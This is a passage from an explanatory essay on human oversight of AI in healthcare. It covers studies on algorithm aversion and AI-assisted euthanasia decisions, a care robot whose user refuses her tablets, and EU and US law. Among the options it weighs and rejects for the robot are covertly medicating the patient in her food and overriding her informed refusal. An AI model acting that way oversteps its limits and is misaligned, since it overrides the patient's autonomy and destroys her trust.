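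Chugunova and Sele call their explanation a hypothesis and say it rests on relatively few studies. The experiments they compare also differ in other ways, such as whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. An experiment that changed only who made the final decision, and kept the task and the machine's track record the same, would test the hypothesis better.

People may need only a little control to feel that a decision is still theirs. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a later study that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A hospital could therefore make a system acceptable by promising that a doctor always makes the final decision, even if the doctor approves nearly every recommendation. A patient who hears this promise should ask how often doctors change the machine's recommendation and how long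 they spend on each case.

### Decisions to switch off life support

People are also reluctant to hand decisions over to machines when a life is at stake. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Everyone read a story, with no physical robot or working software involved.

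Most of the stories were about a man who had been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and would probably never wake up. A human doctor or a robot doctor decided whether to switch off his life support. Participants rated how far they approved of the decision on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first four experiments, they approved of switching it off more when only humans were involved:

| Participants | Comparison | Gap in approval |
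|---|---|---|
| 628 English speakers | Human doctor against robot doctor | 0.76 |
| 301 Czech speakers | Human doctor against robot doctor | 0.52 |
| 285 Finnish speakers | Two humans against teams in which an AI made the recommendation | 0.57 |
| 401 English speakers | Two humans against teams in which an AI made the recommendation | 0.77 |

In some of the teams in the last two rows, a human doctor reviewed the AI's recommendation and made the decision. Another experiment, with 1,154 people, tested every combination of human and machine as adviser and decision maker. Approval was highest when humans filled both roles and lowest when machines did. People therefore still objected to the AI's involvement even when a human made the decision.

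Laakasuo and colleagues report two conditions under which the gap in approval between humans and machines disappeared. In three experiments, participants approved of both about equally for keeping life support on. In another experiment, which described both doctors as highly competent, participants no longer clearly preferred the human for switching life support off but, unlike in those three, approved of the human more for keeping it on.

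The other condition was a request from a conscious patient. 830 people read about a terminally ill patient who could not breathe properly and repeatedly asked to die. When the doctor removed the respirator, the gap between human and robot was 0.29 points and no longer statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, the gap also disappeared for a lethal injection, but in the detailed results participants still approved less of medically assisted death when a robot carried it out.

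The evidence for this second condition is weak. The 95% interval for the gap of 0.29 runs from −0.11 to 0.70, so the gap could be as large as in the other experiments. The initial test of whether the gap varied between kinds of treatment was not significant either. This experiment therefore does not establish that a patient's request makes people more willing to accept a robot's decision, though a request may well have that effect.

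Doubts about the machine's ability explain part of the preference for humans. Participants also approved more of an AI that had been more accurate in the past or could explain its method, though both effects were small. People who suspect that the prognosis is wrong have a good reason to object to switching off life support in particular, because a mistake could not be corrected after the man died. The same reasoning supports leaving other irreversible decisions to people until a machine has a strong record on similar cases.

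These ratings can't show whether a human or a machine would decide better. The participants were not the patient's relatives, and the coma story did not include his wishes about treatment. In a real hospital, a patient's written refusal of treatment or a family's account of the patient's wishes could matter more than whether a human or a machine made the prognosis.

### When Ruth refuses her tablets

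Suppose Ruth's robot reminds her to take her evening tablet and she says no. The robot could respect her refusal, try to persuade her, alert a relative or clinician, or get the medicine into her some other way.

The strongest argument for respecting her refusal is that it is her body, and she has to live with the effects of the tablet. She may also have a good reason the robot does not know about. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide. In 2002 the High Court in London held that a hospital had acted unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman on a ventilator against her wishes, because she was capable of refusing it.

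The best reason for the robot to try to persuade Ruth is that she may be mistaken. If she confuses this tablet with one that upset her stomach last year, staying silent doesn't serve her wishes. The robot can ask why she is refusing, correct the mistake and tell her what may happen if she misses the dose. If she still refuses, it should not nag her or act hurt, for the same reasons that apply to nudges in general.

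Alerting someone makes sense because the robot can't examine Ruth or reliably judge whether she understands her decision, but a nurse can. The call also leaves the final choice open. Its main drawbacks are that it reduces Ruth's privacy and may make her less honest with the robot. She may start claiming to have taken tablets that she has thrown away. Alerts are also likely to be ignored if there are too many. If Ruth refuses a tablet twice a week and the robot reports every refusal, her daughter gets about 100 messages a year. If only two of them matter, her daughter will probably have stopped reading the messages before those two arrive.

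The case for acting is strongest when Ruth can't decide for herself, serious harm is close, nobody can reach her in time and she agreed to the action beforehand. Some insulin pumps meet some of these conditions. They pause or reduce insulin automatically when a sensor shows blood sugar falling, and the user knows this when she puts the pump on. Hiding a refused tablet in Ruth's yoghurt is very different, because the robot may be unable to tell whether she has already taken one, and she would have reason to distrust any food it brought her. In an emergency, a home robot should call an ambulance instead.

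Several facts decide between these options:

| What is known | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Ruth understands what the tablet is for and what missing it could do | Respect her refusal |
| She has a new symptom or says that the prescription has changed | Stop the reminders for now and offer to call the pharmacist |
| One missed dose does little harm, as with most cholesterol tablets | Record the refusal and ask again the next day |
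| A missed dose could soon be dangerous, as with some epilepsy medicines | Tell her so, and that evening alert the person she has chosen |
| She has suddenly become confused | Get medical help, because the confusion may itself be an emergency |
| She has agreed to a particular automatic action | Carry it out within the agreed limits and let her cancel it |

A pharmacist or doctor should decide in advance which of Ruth's medicines belong in which row. When the robot alerts someone, it should ask them to talk to Ruth, not to make her take the tablet. If she clearly understands the risk and has forbidden such calls, the robot should not make one just because it predicts that she would be healthier if she gave in.

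Research on refusal suggests that many people would set stricter limits for a robot than for a human. Laakasuo, Palomäki, Kunnari and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, ran four experiments with 2,150 people, who read about a doctor ordering a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants accepted forced medication less from a robot nurse than from a human one, but preferred that either nurse respect the patient's refusal.

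In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), people saw an agent who respected a patient's autonomy as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who put the patient's health first. A company that designed its robot to seem as trustworthy as possible might therefore make it too ready to override its owner. These studies measured how observers judge such conduct, so they do not settle what Ruth is entitled to.

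### Feeling responsible and being responsible

A robot's appearance may affect how responsible people feel for work they share with it. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (2004), Hinds, Roberts and Jones had 292 students collect parts from drawers with a partner who told them where the parts were. The partner was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. When the partner was a robot, the man secretly operated it and spoke for it.

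| | Humanlike robot | Machinelike robot |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible students felt (1 to 7) | 4.64 | 5.02 |
| Credit they gave the robot (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Reliance on the robot (1 to 5) | 4.60 | 4.42 |

The students felt less responsible with the humanlike robot and gave it more credit, but the difference in reliance was not statistically significant. They felt most responsible (5.24) when the robot looked like a machine and their instructions called it their subordinate. When the instructions called the robot their supervisor, they gave it less credit and blamed it more for mistakes.

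Hinds and colleagues suggest using machinelike robots where personal responsibility matters most. A nurse working with such a robot might feel more responsible for her patients but not necessarily check its advice more carefully. In the experiment, how responsible students felt was almost uncorrelated with how much they relied on their partner (−0.06). They also felt about as responsible with the man (4.81) as with the robots overall, so a more human partner doesn't always make people feel less responsible. The task was simple, lasted about 20 minutes and put nobody at risk.

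People may feel responsible, and be blamed, for things they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The nurse with 200 approvals a day is in this position, because her name is on every decision. Observers sometimes blame people too little. In a study that Chugunova and Sele describe, people found a doctor less at fault for a bad decision if he had followed a decision aid's recommendation. That is too lenient if he had the time and knowledge to notice the error.

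A robot can't compensate Ruth or lose a licence, so responsibility has to stay with people and organisations. It is fairest to divide it by what each could have known and changed. If the software confuses two medicines, the manufacturer should be responsible. If a nurse has 2.4 minutes for each case, the care service should be responsible for the errors she had no time to find. The nurse is responsible for ignoring an obvious mistake in a case she did read. Ruth bears the risk of refusing a tablet if she understood what could happen, but not the risk of a hidden fault in the robot.

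### Skills that fade without practice

The final say is also less useful to a person who has forgotten how to do the work. Bainbridge argued that automation weakens the skills operators need to take over. They lose their sense of timing when they stop controlling a plant by hand, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet they have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

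She also reported a concern about the next generation of operators. Those who supervised the early automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors would not have that experience. Similarly, a medical trainee who always sees the machine's answer first may never acquire skills that an experienced doctor has but can lose.

Recent evidence from medicine is consistent with this concern. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. Their main comparison covered only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in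 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

Lost skill is a plausible explanation, but the study did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier. When they used the software in the later period, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was below the earlier rate without it. Unless the software made them worse while they were using it, something else probably contributed to the fall. The study covered only a few months on either side of the change, so it can't show whether the effect lasts or whether practice reverses it.

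Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A clinic could have doctors examine some recorded cases without the software and then show them what they missed. This would maintain their skills without depriving patients of the software's help. Ruth has the same problem on a smaller scale. If her robot sorts her tablets for a year and then goes away for repairs, she may no longer know which to take in the morning. She could keep an up-to-date written list and sort the tablets herself once a week while the robot checks.

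### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time for each decision, but a service that gives its nurse 2.4 minutes would struggle to show that her oversight is effective.

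These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing who qualifies for essential public benefits or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, including many medical devices.

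A companion robot that only talks and gives reminders may fall into neither group. But since February 2025 the Act has banned some AI practices in any product. One is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't always avoid this rule by having a person approve the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A care service that adopts nearly all of a program's recommendations could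 face the same argument, although the case did not concern care.

Whether health advice falls under medical device law depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer gives its product. In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. These rules cover advice for patients as well as for doctors, and makers of devices for laypeople must reduce the risk that users misread the results. A general chatbot usually falls outside the rules if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

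Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software from medical device regulation, but only if the software advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that recommends a treatment to a patient does not qualify. A separate exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, so an app that suggests a daily walk is usually exempt.

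If a machine's decision injures someone in the EU, a new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim compensation from the manufacturer. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Claims against a doctor or a care service still depend mostly on national law, which usually requires them to have taken reasonable care. For Ruth's family, the most useful evidence in either kind of case would be a record of what the robot recommended, what it did and who had a chance to stop it.
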